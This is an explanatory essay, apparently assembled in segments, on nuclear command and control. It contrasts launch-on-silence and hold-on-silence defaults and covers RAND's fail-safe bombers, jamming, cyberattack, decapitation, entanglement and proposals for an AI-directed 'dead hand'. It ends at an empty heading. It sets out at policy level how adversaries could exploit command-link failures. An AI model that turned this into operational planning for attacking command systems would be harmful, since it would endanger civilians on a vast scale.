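# How Adversaries Can Exploit What Weapons Do When Command Falls Silent: Launch by Default or Hold by Default

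## What a weapon does when its orders stop

Military command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a government directs its weapons. Scientific American's *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* (1985) argued that the systems that carry orders may matter as much as the weapons for deterring an attack and preventing escalation, though debate about nuclear war tends to focus on the weapons. Command systems can break down, and an enemy can break them on purpose, so someone has to decide in advance what a weapon or its crew will do when no orders arrive. An adversary who knows or guesses that decision can try to exploit it.

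The US Air Force faced this problem in the 1950s with its nuclear bombers. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which flew them, kept them on a few dozen poorly protected airfields, where a surprise Soviet attack could destroy them before they took off. Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Air Force, studied this weakness for years. They concluded in *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) that a sensibly planned attack would probably give no unambiguous warning before the bombs fell. The bombers would therefore have to take off on doubtful warnings, including false alarms, and some would be on their way to the Soviet Union before anyone knew whether there was a war.

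If the radio fails, the crews can follow one of two rules. They can continue to their targets unless somebody recalls them, or they can turn back at a point fixed beforehand unless somebody orders them on. RAND called the second procedure "fail-safe" and warned that without it, deciding to take off came close to deciding to attack.

Jamming the radio has opposite effects under the two rules. If the alarm is false, any bomber that misses the recall under "continue unless recalled" flies on and starts a war by itself, while a bomber under "return unless ordered on" goes home. If the alarm is real, jamming doesn't stop bombers that continue by default, but bombers waiting for a go-order turn around, so the attacker stops them without having to shoot them down.

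In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (December 1958), Wohlstetter argued for the turn-back rule, or fail-safe, mostly on numerical grounds. If bombers attacked unless recalled, then with hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms, the chance that at least one crew would miss a recall "would rapidly approach certainty". Under fail-safe, the same radio faults in a real war would keep only a small percentage of the striking force from attacking.

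In Air Force tests, the go-order reached 95% of the aircraft, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a 1958 paper in which the head of the Air Force explained the procedure to the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If a recall did no better, and each aircraft missed it independently of the others, about five of a hundred bombers would fly on, and the chance of all hundred turning back would be 0.95 to the hundredth power, or about 0.6%. Even if only one aircraft in a thousand missed a given recall, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of the hundred bombers attacked over the course of ten false alarms. Under fail-safe, bombers that miss the go-order turn back, so the same 5% failure rate would mean that about 95 of a hundred go on to their targets when the President wants them to.

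But Wohlstetter's small percentage depends on radios failing independently, as they do with ordinary faults. A jammer tries to silence all of them together, and if it succeeds against a fail-safe force, the whole force turns back. The percentage is a fair estimate of how much of the force accidents would send home, but not of what an enemy could do by planning around the procedure.

SAC adopted fail-safe anyway, though slowly. *Nuclear Heuristics*, a 2009 collection of Wohlstetter's writings that the U.S. Department of Defense hosts, lists it among the RAND proposals that took longest to win acceptance. On 1 March 1958 the Air Force chief of staff instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert bombers automatically in a defense emergency, with orders to turn back unless they received a go-order. This appealed because SAC could get its bombers off their vulnerable airfields early and leave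 the decision about war until later. Keeping them grounded until the evidence was clear would have reduced the risk of accidents but made them a more tempting target.

President Eisenhower asked about a compromise in which the bombers would circle at the turn-back point for a while, so that a late order might still reach them. The Joint Chiefs liked the idea. But according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*, the war plans already stretched nearly every aircraft to its maximum range, so only a small percentage had enough fuel to wait. Waiting would also only have delayed the decision, since a circling crew that hears nothing eventually has to fly on to its target or turn back.

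Missiles don't allow even that much delay. Nobody can reliably call one back because, according to Wohlstetter's RAND paper, every method of recall or deflection carries its own risk of electronic or mechanical failure, so the turn-back point has to come before launch.

### The quarrel at the United Nations

The fail-safe procedure caused a diplomatic incident in the spring of 1958. A United Press report had suggested that SAC bombers set off en masse toward the Soviet Union whenever radar picked up false echoes. Wohlstetter called the report inaccurate, and Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* stated that no SAC aircraft had ever reached its fail-safe point in an emergency scramble caused by unidentified radar blips. The Soviet Union still complained to the Security Council on 18 April. Eisenhower was distressed that press releases with apparent Defense Department approval had led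 to the protest, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*. The fail-safe concept, however, had been public since November 1957.

The UN Security Council's *Eight Hundred and Seventeenth Meeting* (1958) records that on 2 May ten members voted for an American plan for an Arctic inspection zone, and the Soviet Union vetoed it. Henry Cabot Lodge, for the United States, said after the veto that the Soviet complaint looked like an attempt to keep American bombers on the ground as "sitting ducks for a surprise attack". Arkady Sobolev, the Soviet delegate, then said that only a halt to the flights could prevent "a spontaneous outbreak of atomic war". The Council then rejected the Soviet draft, which called for an end to the flights, by nine votes to one, with Sweden abstaining.

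Both delegates had a point. Crews were briefed to turn back, but a Soviet radar operator could not tell a bomber with that instruction from one without it, so fail-safe protected the United States against its own mistakes much better than it reassured the Soviet Union. American officials preferred to rely on distance. Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told the National Security Council that SAC planned its flights to avoid setting off the Soviet early warning system, and that Washington expected Moscow to take the same care. He conceded that there was "a certain risk" in this.

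### Launch default and hold default

The bomber rules are two cases of a general choice. A *command link* is any channel that carries orders, or proof that commanders are alive, to those who control weapons. A *launch default* is a rule to fire weapons, or move toward firing them, when the command link goes silent. It is also called "fail-deadly" or "dead-man" design. A *hold default*, also called "positive command", is a rule to keep weapons unfired unless a valid order arrives. By May 1958 American officials had renamed fail-safe "positive control", a name Wohlstetter thought less descriptive. SAC's automatic takeoff was not a launch default, because it was triggered by a warning, not by silence, and the crews still needed an order before they could attack.

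The choice between launching and holding by default reflects what specialists call the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always fire when a legitimate authority orders it, even after a surprise attack, and must never fire otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *Pressing the Button*, credit the phrase to the political scientist Peter Feaver. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that measures that serve one demand often endanger the other, and they add a third demand, for unusually strict civilian control. Wohlstetter's group had worried about a similar pair of errors, a false alarm that could commit a country to war by mistake and false reassurance that could leave it open to a first strike.

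A launch default roughly matches the "always" side of the dilemma, and a hold default matches the "never" side. Lewis and Tertrais put "dead hand" systems, which would launch even with the political leaders dead, at the extreme "always" end. They distinguish these from Perimeter, a Soviet-built system that keeps a person in the decision. Strictly, though, "always" means that weapons fire when there *is* a valid order. A launch default fires when no order has come, on the assumption that the commanders would have given one. Its defenders can reply that the government did give the order in advance, on the condition that its leaders were dead. But the equipment cannot test whether they are dead, only whether messages have stopped.

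A hold default has a different weakness, because the weapons act only if the link still works to carry the order. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, from 1959, called positive signals "essential to avoid war by accident or miscalculation", and in the same passage required that the centers of decision and the network connecting them to the forces keep working under attack. At the time, SAC communicated with its bases over civilian telephone lines.

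### Three ways to cut a link

A modern command link has several channels. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) lists land lines, undersea cables, satellites and relay aircraft that connect the President, through command centers, to submarines, bombers and missile crews. If an attack destroys the fixed centers, aircraft can take over from them. To silence the link, an attacker has to disable every channel that a given weapon can use, or stop the leaders at the top from giving orders.

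Jamming drowns a radio or satellite signal in noise at the receiver. Because it doesn't harm anyone or destroy anything, the commanders are still alive, the weapons are still ready, and any cable links still work. The signal returns when the jamming stops.

A cyberattack targets the computers that write, route, check or display messages. The antennas and cables may still be working, and the commanders may even believe that their order went out. Jamming can also create this false belief, but the problem is worse in a cyberattack because the fault may persist until somebody finds it.

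Decapitation is an attack meant to kill or cut off the people who can order the use of weapons. In its pure form, it leaves communications working but nobody with the authority to give orders. In practice, bombs that kill commanders are likely to wreck some of their equipment too, and some leaders may survive but be out of reach. Feaver and Geers point out that a nuclear war could kill some of the President's lawful successors and cut off others. They add that links to various officials could come back and then fail again, so that more than one person has reason to think they are in command.

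All of these can look the same to a missile crew, which receives no valid message. The crew may have clues, since a jammed receiver may pick up noise where a destroyed headquarters would leave a quiet channel. But equipment failure can look like either, and the Defense Department says nuclear explosions can themselves disrupt some American channels for minutes or hours. An attacker can also use several methods at once.

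Peace is another innocent cause of silence. On an ordinary day, no order to fire arrives because nobody wants to fire. A hold default handles this easily. A launch default works only if the crew or the machine expects a regular signal that command is still functioning and can react when it stops. Drones that react to a lost connection depend on the same kind of expectation. The designer of a launch default therefore has to keep routine signals running in peacetime, and an adversary can interrupt them whenever it chooses.

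Three terms keep the possible failures apart. *Induced silence* is the loss of a command link that an adversary causes on purpose. *False silence* is the loss of a link, by attack or accident, while the commanders are alive and have not ordered fire. A *blocked order* is a valid order to fire that does not arrive, or that nobody is left to give. The outcomes then look like this:

| | Launch default | Hold default |
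|---|---|---|
| **Commanders really lost** | The weapons fire, as the designers intended, with nobody left to reconsider. | The weapons stay unfired. This is a blocked order, unless somebody else has authority to give one. |
| **Commanders only cut off** | The weapons fire against the wishes of living commanders who have not ordered it. False silence may start a war. | The weapons stay unfired. That is right if the commanders wanted no attack, and a blocked order if they wanted one. |

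The lower right cell contains two opposite results because a loss of contact doesn't show what the commanders wanted. The upper left cell is also ambiguous. Commanders can die in an accident or a conventional raid, and a system that detects only the loss of contact would launch nuclear weapons in those cases too.

If the cause of silence were random, a government could estimate how often each cause occurs and choose whether its weapons launch or hold by default accordingly. Wohlstetter did more or less this with radio faults. But an adversary can partly choose the cause, and may do so after learning which default the government chose.

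### Why nobody can authenticate silence

Crews can check where an order came from. According to War on the Rocks, American launch crews who receive one open a safe, compare the code inside with the code in the message, and proceed only if the two match. Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authentication codes, which prove that the sender is entitled to give the order, from enabling codes, which unlock the missile or the warhead. In 1958, Time reported that SAC bomber crews who received a go-order had to run several cross-checks on the message and its frequency, to guard against decoys, and then wait for a further confirming order.

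A code can't distinguish a dead commander from a jammed one, because a code is part of a message and in both cases no message arrives. Codes are still worth adding to the regular signals that show commanders are alive, because they stop an enemy from killing the commanders and then impersonating them. But an enemy can still make live commanders seem dead by jamming those signals.

An attacker's easiest move against either kind of force is to block its genuine signals, and the default determines what that achieves. Blocking them is enough to stop a hold-default force from firing. To make that force fire, the attacker would have to forge an order and defeat the codes. Making a launch-default force fire takes much less work, because the attacker only has to keep the signals out for long enough and get past any *gate*, a further condition that must be met before the system moves toward firing.

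Codes also have a drawback for the side that relies on them. A garbled order that fails the check counts as no order, and each extra confirmation is another message that might not arrive. If each message independently has a 95% chance of getting through, an order that needs two messages has about a 90% chance. Under a hold default, precautions against forged orders therefore make blocked orders somewhat more likely.

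### Veto rules and approval rules

The same structure appears wherever a person supervises an automatic response. A system that detects an attack and selects a reply can treat a human's silence as consent or as refusal. Under a *veto rule*, it carries out the reply unless a human stops it within a time limit. Under an *approval rule*, it does nothing until a human agrees. For bombers, "continue unless recalled" was a veto rule, and fail-safe was an approval rule.

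Assurances that a human can override an automated weapon often leave out the important question of what happens when the human can't be heard. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish supervised autonomy, in which a system acts under human oversight, from full autonomy, in which for a time there is no oversight. Under a veto rule, where the weapon acts unless its operator stops it, cutting the operator's link turns supervised autonomy into full autonomy without anyone having decided that it should. The same cut under an approval rule makes the automatic response unavailable, which could also be disastrous if the attack is real.

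An operator may also be silent while the link is working, because he or she missed the alert or was still thinking when time ran out. Horowitz and colleagues warn in particular about automation bias, the tendency of people in a crisis to surrender their judgment to the system. Under a veto rule, an operator who defers to the machine does nothing, and the reply goes ahead. Under an approval rule, the same operator would probably approve too readily, but approval is an act that can carry a code. When an operator only fails to object, nobody examining the machine afterwards could tell whether he or she had agreed, hesitated or lost contact.

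A state might still accept a veto rule, which treats silence as consent, because a reply that has to wait for approval may come too late or never. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most afraid that a first strike would destroy their ability to retaliate to be the most willing to tolerate risky automation. Some of those states will also have fragile command links, and for them a veto rule would be both unusually attractive and unusually easy for an enemy to set off.

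## The case that launching on silence gives attackers the worse lever

In *America Needs a Dead Hand* (2019, hosted by Air University), the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an automated launch system for the United States. They argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and military AI were leaving the President too little time to choose a response and send orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) noted the proposal's similarity to the Soviet "Dead Hand". The American system would have detected attacks itself, so it was more than a launch default, but it raised the same worries as one. Lowther admitted in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that the interest it drew was "mostly critical".

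O'Brien (2019) gave the most direct reply in *Whither Skynet*, calling an autonomous nuclear command system "a recipe for disaster". But much of the case against a launch default comes from work on related problems. Andrew Futter and Herbert Lin wrote about hacking, and James Acton wrote about conventional attacks that incidentally damage nuclear command.

Their combined argument is that an attacker can cut a command link more easily than forge an order, and a launch default treats the cut as evidence of an attack. Because the link is down, the people with authority to stop the launch can't reach the weapons in time, and nobody can undo the launch afterward.

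### From a cut link to a launch

Futter (2016), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, divides cyberattacks on nuclear forces into two kinds. Disabling attacks stop the forces from working, for instance by jamming communications so that orders don't get through. Enabling attacks cause a launch or an explosion by feeding false warnings to early-warning systems, sending launch orders or breaking into the weapons. Futter thinks hacking the weapons' software directly would probably be very difficult.

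Against a launch default, jamming moves from the first kind to the second, because it may bring about a launch without any forged order.

The attack also doesn't have to last. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, Acton (2020) considers a permanent cyber "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear command fanciful, because the enemy could eventually find analog or even nonelectronic ways to use its weapons. He thinks a cyberattack could at best be a "pause button". A hold-default force recovers when the pause ends, but a force that launches after thirty minutes without a signal would launch during a thirty-one-minute pause, so the pause does as much harm as a permanent cut.

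Acton also gives a reason to doubt that the silence would be complete. Nuclear-armed states probably run several command systems side by side, and one cyberattack is unlikely to work equally well against all of them. This redundancy protects well if a single central post applies the launch default and any surviving channel can prevent a launch. It protects much less if every base or submarine applies the rule for itself, because an attacker or an ordinary fault then only has to isolate one of them. Acton worries that fear of cyberattack will push states toward local control, and that they may give launch authority to the relatively large number of junior officers who could issue an order without electronic communications.

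Many senior American officers rate the cyber threat to the present nuclear command system as "fairly minimal", according to *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), because even its newer parts plug into old point-to-point wiring with few connections to anything else. But the Pentagon is replacing that wiring with networks, and in 2020 General John Hyten described nuclear command as intertwined with the planned network linking the sensors and weapons of all the services. The officers' rating also covers only hacking, and a link can fail without an attack. In 2010 a badly installed circuit card cut launch crews in Wyoming off from 50 missiles for an hour. Futter quotes the computer scientist Peter Neumann's warning that failures that can happen by accident can often be caused on purpose.

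People already take the second step, from silence to the belief that an attack is under way, too readily. Acton discusses this in connection with *predelegation*, permission given in advance for subordinates to use weapons under stated conditions, such as loss of contact. He warns that an officer with such permission might mistake a local communications failure for an attack. His example comes from Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who found that the officers he interviewed tended to regard a communications blackout as an attack. Acton calls the example dated, because blackouts are far less likely now and the United States no longer predelegates launch authority, but he still finds the officers' inclination significant.

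Futter describes other pressures toward the same mistake. Operators have a reason to suspect hackers if they would otherwise be blamed for a breakdown. A government that thinks its enemy could attack without leaving traces may conclude that it is under attack even when it finds none. Futter also cites the political scientist Stephen Cimbala, who fears that a state might strike first instead of waiting if its warning and response systems suddenly failed.

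A person may or may not make these mistakes during a silence. The designers of a launch default make the inference in advance for every silence that lasts long enough, including those with causes they did not foresee. A gate can exclude some silences, but only if the designers anticipated their causes.

O'Brien doubts that better software would solve this. Lowther and McGiffin cited a computer's mastery of the board game Go, and he replied that a Go player always knows which stones are on the board. In a war, the enemy attacks the sensors and networks that supply this kind of information. O'Brien asks how an automated system that struggles with ambiguous data would handle losing its data feeds. That objection is weaker now because AI systems have become much better with ambiguous data since 2019. But even a very capable system can't tell whether commanders are dead or their communications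 are jammed if it sees the same silence in both cases.

His other objection doesn't depend on the state of AI. He asks how a system tolerant enough to ignore interruptions could still solve the problem it was built to solve. If the system uses a timer, a longer wait gives engineers more time to repair a fault before it causes a launch, but it also gives an enemy who has killed the leadership more time to destroy the missiles.

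When early-warning equipment mistakenly reports incoming missiles, Acton notes, the error becomes clear once no missiles arrive, although the minutes before that could be particularly dangerous. Silence from a broken link, however, keeps looking like decapitation until someone restores the link.

Under a launch default, the communications failure that starts the countdown also removes the means of stopping it, even if the commanders are alive, aware of the fault and desperate to intervene. If false radar signals had started the countdown instead, the commanders could at least telephone. Once the missiles launch, nobody can reliably recall them.

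### Entanglement

An enemy fighting a conventional war may also cause the silence without giving any thought to nuclear weapons, because of *entanglement*, the sharing of satellites, radars or communications between nuclear and conventional forces. A volume of Russian and Chinese views from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace uses the word more broadly, to include missiles and aircraft that can carry either type of warhead and the threat that nonnuclear weapons pose to nuclear ones. Shared communication links matter most for a launch default, because silence on them triggers the launch.

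According to Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, a state generally needed nuclear weapons to attack its enemy's nuclear command system during the Cold War. If the system went dead and a fault wasn't to blame, a nuclear attack was therefore a reasonable guess. It is a much worse guess now that precise conventional missiles, antisatellite weapons or hacking could also be the cause. Acton (2018), in *Escalation Through Entanglement*, adds that nonnuclear weapons increasingly threaten equipment shared by nuclear and conventional forces, even in space or far from any likely battlefield.

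Acton's later essay, *For Better or for Worse* (2019), gives three further reasons why the danger is growing. The United States, and probably Russia and China, increasingly rely on equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. American cost-cutting since the Cold War has left fewer backups. All three countries are also developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the enemy's command and communications. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* lists convenience, lower cost and flexibility as the motives for sharing equipment.

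In what Acton calls an "incidental attack", one side hits equipment shared by the other's conventional and nuclear forces. It means to weaken the conventional forces but also damages the nuclear command system.

American satellites are Acton's clearest example. Early-warning satellites watch for nuclear missiles, but they also cue the defenses that shoot down nonnuclear ones. If those defenses were working well in a war in Europe or Asia, Russia or China might attack the satellites just to get its conventional missiles through, without any nuclear purpose. Under the plans Acton described in 2018, the United States would rely on only six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with aircraft and some ground stations as backup. General William Shelton, who then ran the Air Force's space command, said in 2014 that losing even one warning satellite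 could end continuous coverage of all possible launch sites.

A government that loses a warning satellite is less able to detect an attack, but it can still send orders to its forces. Losing communications satellites is closer to the silence that would trigger a launch by default. Lin (2021), in *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a slide presentation that shares its title with Futter's paper, lists the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) satellites among the systems that serve both conventional and nuclear missions. In one of his scenarios, Russia or China attacks such systems early in a conflict to weaken American conventional forces, and Washington interprets this as an attempt to weaken its nuclear forces.

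Suppose the United States had a launch default, which it doesn't. The enemy jams or disables communications satellites and hits ground stations because American ships and aircraft are using them. Relay aircraft still carry the signal that shows the commanders are alive, until bad luck or a further attack stops that too. Acton regards aircraft as the least vulnerable channel at present, but he expects that long-range hypersonic interceptors could threaten them. Once the signal stops, the system detects the silence that its designers associated with the President's death, even though the enemy never targeted the President.

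Western attacks on Russian command could create the same danger, which is less hypothetical there because the Soviet Union did develop a system of this general type. NATO keeps only small forces in and around the Baltic states and would have to reinforce them quickly against a Russian attack. Acton thinks the United States would probably try to gain time with conventional strikes deep inside Russia, including on command and communications. Russian specialists disagree about how exposed their nuclear command is. Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov judged it isolated and probably safe from hackers, though they thought the radio channels to satellites were more vulnerable. Sergey Rogov feared that a cyberattack could paralyze the entire system. The first three still argue, in Russia Matters' *Entanglement*, that entanglement could turn a local conventional war into a global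 nuclear one, and that officials underestimate the danger because they expect any escalation to be deliberate.

In these scenarios, someone's ability to decline to retaliate protects both sides. The 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review threatened to consider a nuclear response to nonnuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. Acton objected that such attacks would almost certainly kill nobody, while the response could start a war that killed tens or hundreds of millions. He thought Russia and China might well assume that a President wouldn't carry out the threat. A launch default would make the threat more believable by removing the choice to decline, but it would also trigger the same disproportionate response if the attacker had misjudged or had only wanted to get some missiles past a defense.

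Launching on silence would also undermine the easiest remedy. Acton suggests teaching military staffs that attacks on shared equipment may have conventional motives, so that they think twice before responding. That knowledge can help a crew or a president decide, but it has no effect on a launch triggered by a timer, unless someone finds a way for the system to detect motive.

Some invented figures illustrate how far entanglement can weaken silence as evidence. Suppose that during a conventional war there is a 20% chance that attacks on shared equipment silence the link for long enough to cause a launch, and a 2% chance that the enemy decapitates the government, with the same result. If the two never happen together, a long silence means decapitation in only 2 cases out of 22, or about 9%. Adding a gate that every real decapitation passes, but only one false silence in twenty, would cut the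 chance of a mistaken launch from 20% to 1%. Since the chance of a real decapitation is only 2%, one launch in three would still be a mistake.

The Atlantic Council's *Are dual-capable weapon systems destabilizing* takes a much calmer view, noting that the United States and other nations have operated dual-capable systems and carried out strikes against them without a nuclear war following. It suggests there may even be "deterrence through entanglement", in which leaders leave such systems alone because attacking them is too risky. That record is reassuring where governments still have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it offers little evidence about a launch default, which removes that decision. Deterrence through entanglement would also require the attacker to know which equipment was too dangerous to attack.

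Critics of launch defaults would rather make silence less likely. One option is to separate nuclear and conventional systems, though Acton thinks the cost would be a serious barrier. Missiles that can carry either warhead would also cause trouble, since a warning system can't identify which kind is coming. He prefers to put 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites used for other purposes. Each would be less capable than a dedicated satellite, but an enemy would have to destroy many more of them. O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, redundant infrastructure and aerial refueling for the President's aircraft, which would keep a living commander in contact for longer.

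### The secrecy problem

A launch default can deter an attack only if the attacker knows about it. Horowitz and colleagues therefore say it seems odd that the Soviet Union didn't tell the Americans about Perimeter. Former Soviet officers explained that the system was meant for their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to launch on an ambiguous warning if retaliation was assured even after their deaths.

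That is a serious argument for a launch default, and it works even if the default is secret. But a secret launch default is most dangerous in a conventional war. An enemy choosing which satellites and command posts to hit doesn't know that destroying some of them could trigger a nuclear launch, so it has no reason to avoid them.

Announcing the system would help only if adversaries believed the announcement. Horowitz and colleagues compare automation with the game of chicken, in which a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. But automation is mostly software, which is hard to show to an enemy before a crisis. A state that automates its retaliation but can't prove it is like a driver who can no longer swerve but whose opponent doesn't know it.

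To be convincing, a state would have to publish details that are useful to attackers. If it announces that it will launch its missiles after an hour without contact and some further sign of attack, anyone who wants to trigger a launch learns how long to block contact and what sign to imitate. Such imitation would be familiar to intelligence services. O'Brien observes that before a crisis an adversary has every incentive to flood sensors with misleading data.

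Codes don't have this weakness, since a state can explain publicly how its crews check an order and still keep the code secret. A state whose weapons launch by default can hide only the conditions that trigger a launch.

Some conditions are much harder to fake than others. Accounts of Perimeter describe sensors for light, radiation, seismic shock and pressure, which could detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. An attacker can't easily imitate all those signals without exploding a nuclear weapon, so a state could publish such a condition at less risk. But once it was published, an attacker that wanted to kill the leadership and avoid retaliation would know to use conventional weapons. A condition strict enough to publish safely fails to deter some attacks on the leadership, and loosening it to cover conventional attacks brings back the problem of entanglement.

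A government could reveal that the system exists but not how it works. Attackers would then know that decapitation might not prevent retaliation, but not which satellites to leave alone. This vagueness also weakens the threat. The Institute for Security and Technology (2020) points out that if weapons might be used even when nobody has crossed a red line, the target has little reason to respect the line. An enemy that fears that a broken satellite could trigger a launch gains less from restraint and may consider destroying the missiles first.

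### Who would set off weapons aimed at themselves?

The main reply is that missiles under a launch default are normally aimed at the state most likely to cut the link, so a state that deliberately triggered a launch would bring about its own destruction. Acton, who holds a similar view, thinks no state is likely to try to detonate another's nuclear weapons, and he considers such interference a less serious danger than unintended escalation.

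The reply rebuts the crudest version of the case, in which an enemy jams the link to cause a launch. A known launch default also has a real advantage. Acton describes how a state planning to destroy another's nuclear forces might use a cyberattack to delay retaliation while it hunted down the weapons. If the victim has a hold default, the delay helps the attacker. If the victim is known to have a launch default, the attacker has a strong reason to avoid causing a delay. A rival might even have reason to help keep its enemy's communications working.

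But the reply holds only if whoever cuts the link knows what will happen and would suffer for it. A faulty card can cut the link without anyone intending it, and the makers of malware may not know where it will end up. Acton warns that code written for a conventional network could spread into nuclear systems, and that isolating those systems from other networks doesn't reliably prevent this. Malware usually has to be tailored to one target and becomes useless once the target discovers it, so its makers can't properly test what else it will do.

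The reply also doesn't resolve the problem of entanglement, in which the attacker wants to survive but thinks it is hitting a conventional target. It would hold back if it knew about the launch default and which links the system depended on, but a government has reason to conceal those links. Even an attacker that knew both could misjudge the timer, or cut the last working channel without realizing that the others had already failed.

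The critics' strongest arguments concern accident and entanglement, though they are not quite about what attackers can deliberately exploit, since nobody in these scenarios is trying to cause a launch.

Only third parties might both want the launch and escape the missiles. Lin lists a false-flag operation by terrorists among the ways to provoke nuclear use. Acton allows that a nihilistic group might try to detonate a state's weapons, but doubts that it could acquire the means. His doubt concerns groups that would have to take control of a weapon. If the weapons launch by default, a group would need only to block the signals from command and meet the system's conditions for launch, which is easier, though perhaps still beyond it.

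## The case that holding on silence gives attackers the worse lever

Under a hold default, an attacker can escape retaliation by stopping the launch order, without having to find and destroy every weapon. John Steinbruner, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution, made this argument in "Nuclear Decapitation", an essay in *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1981–82. If killing a few people or cutting a few communication links can stop retaliation, a first strike on command becomes attractive no matter how many weapons survive it. The number of missiles and bombers that would survive a surprise attack is therefore a poor measure of whether a country can hit back.

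Suppose an imaginary country has 1,000 warheads and a strict hold default. An attacker who destroys 90% of the warheads still faces 100 in return. If the attacker instead targets the command link, with a 90% chance of silencing it, all 1,000 warheads survive, but they launch only if the attack fails. The average retaliation is 100 warheads in both cases, but targeting the link cuts the attacker's chance of ruin from 100% to 10%.

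Doubling the arsenal to 2,000 warheads would let 200 survive an attack on the weapons, but an attack on the command link would still work nine times out of ten. Adding channels helps more. An attacker that has to silence five channels, with an independent 90% chance against each, succeeds about 59% of the time. The attacker's real chance is probably higher, because a planned attack would target all the channels together, and killing the people entitled to give the order would stop it whatever channels remained.

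A 10% chance of ruin should deter a government that could have peace instead, but in a bad crisis leaders may stop believing that peace is available. A government that expects war within days weighs that chance against the risk of losing its own command first if it waits. When both sides have fragile command links, each has this reason to strike early and knows that the other does too.

A hold default depends on a few people, and they can also fail without dying. Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, examined the burdens that modern forces place on decision makers and the "very predictable difficulties" they are likely to have. A leader who is alive and in contact but can't decide leaves the weapons unfired, just as a dead one does.

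By the mid-1980s, American specialists generally accepted that a small nuclear attack, or even sabotage or jamming in a crisis, could disrupt the country's command system. The defense budgets for 1985 to 1989 made a major commitment to improving it. Better communication links reduce the weakness of a hold default while keeping its protection against false silence, so they are the obvious first remedy for a country that can afford them.

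The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* treats the growing vulnerability of other countries' command systems as a greater danger than the weaknesses of the American system. A country with a vulnerable system may feel compelled to protect its arsenal in ways that set off an arms race, or even an accidental or unauthorized nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* similarly concludes that the less confident a state is that it can retaliate, the more likely it is to bring AI into its forces in dangerous ways.

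A hold default with a weak command link can do harm even if nobody attacks it, because it gives the state reasons to launch on early warning, let junior officers fire, or hand the decision to a machine. For a state with a poor command system, the realistic alternative to a launch default may be a hold default that its own government doesn't trust and will abandon in a crisis. Critics of launch defaults usually compare them with a hold default that works.

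The weakest part of Steinbruner's argument is how much the attacker has to know. The attacker can't test its 90% estimate beforehand or be sure that the weapons will stay unfired when communications fail. Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. A Soviet planner who suspected this couldn't assume that cutting off American command would prevent a launch. Such doubt protects a state whose official rule is to hold, but only because the enemy suspects that the rule has exceptions.

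### What Lowther and McGiffin would automate

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin shared the fear of a President who cannot get an order out, but they blamed shrinking warning times more than cut links. Their 2019 article, hosted by Air University, noted that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes, and submarine-launched ones to about 15. A RAND engineer they quoted thought a hypersonic cruise missile might leave six minutes. In that time, the command system must detect the attack, the President must decide on a response, and the order must reach the forces. Lowther later described the danger as running out of time before both the "thick line" (the full peacetime network) and the "thin line" (the part meant to survive an attack) had failed.

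They proposed that the President decide in advance which response would follow each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out, without further human input.

In this design, the machine would act on its own assessment that an attack was on the way, not on silence. Lowther and McGiffin stressed that this made it "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch". To set it off, an enemy would have to make the machine detect an attack, so jamming alone wouldn't be enough. But the system could also fire while the President was alive, in contact and still deciding, whereas a launch default that waits for silence would not.

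It also leaves a gap in the case that worried them most. Their list of threats includes cruise missiles that fly low, follow winding routes and may escape radar. If such a missile killed the President without being noticed on the way in, a system that launches on detecting inbound weapons would not launch. It would need a further rule for explosions or silence, and the article doesn't supply one.

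Lowther and McGiffin were less committed to the idea than their title suggests. They offered it as one of four options. The United States could also build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for instance by putting missiles on roads and railways, adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack coming, or station missiles near its adversaries' borders, so that those adversaries had equally little time and a reason to negotiate. They wrote that choosing among these was not their "primary concern". They also conceded that AI fails often, and that a learning system would be hard to build because it could not learn from repeated nuclear wars as it can from repeated games of Go.

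They returned to the subject in 2024 with "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) cite both articles as arguments that the United States needs such a system to deter nuclear attack.

Lowther and McGiffin's most interesting evidence is a brief claim that, after the United States learned about Perimeter, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. If this dead-hand system caused the change, it protected the leaders it was built to avenge. But a government has other reasons to spare enemy leaders, above all the need for someone who can agree to stop the war, and the article doesn't show which reason led to the change.

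#### The critics and the replies

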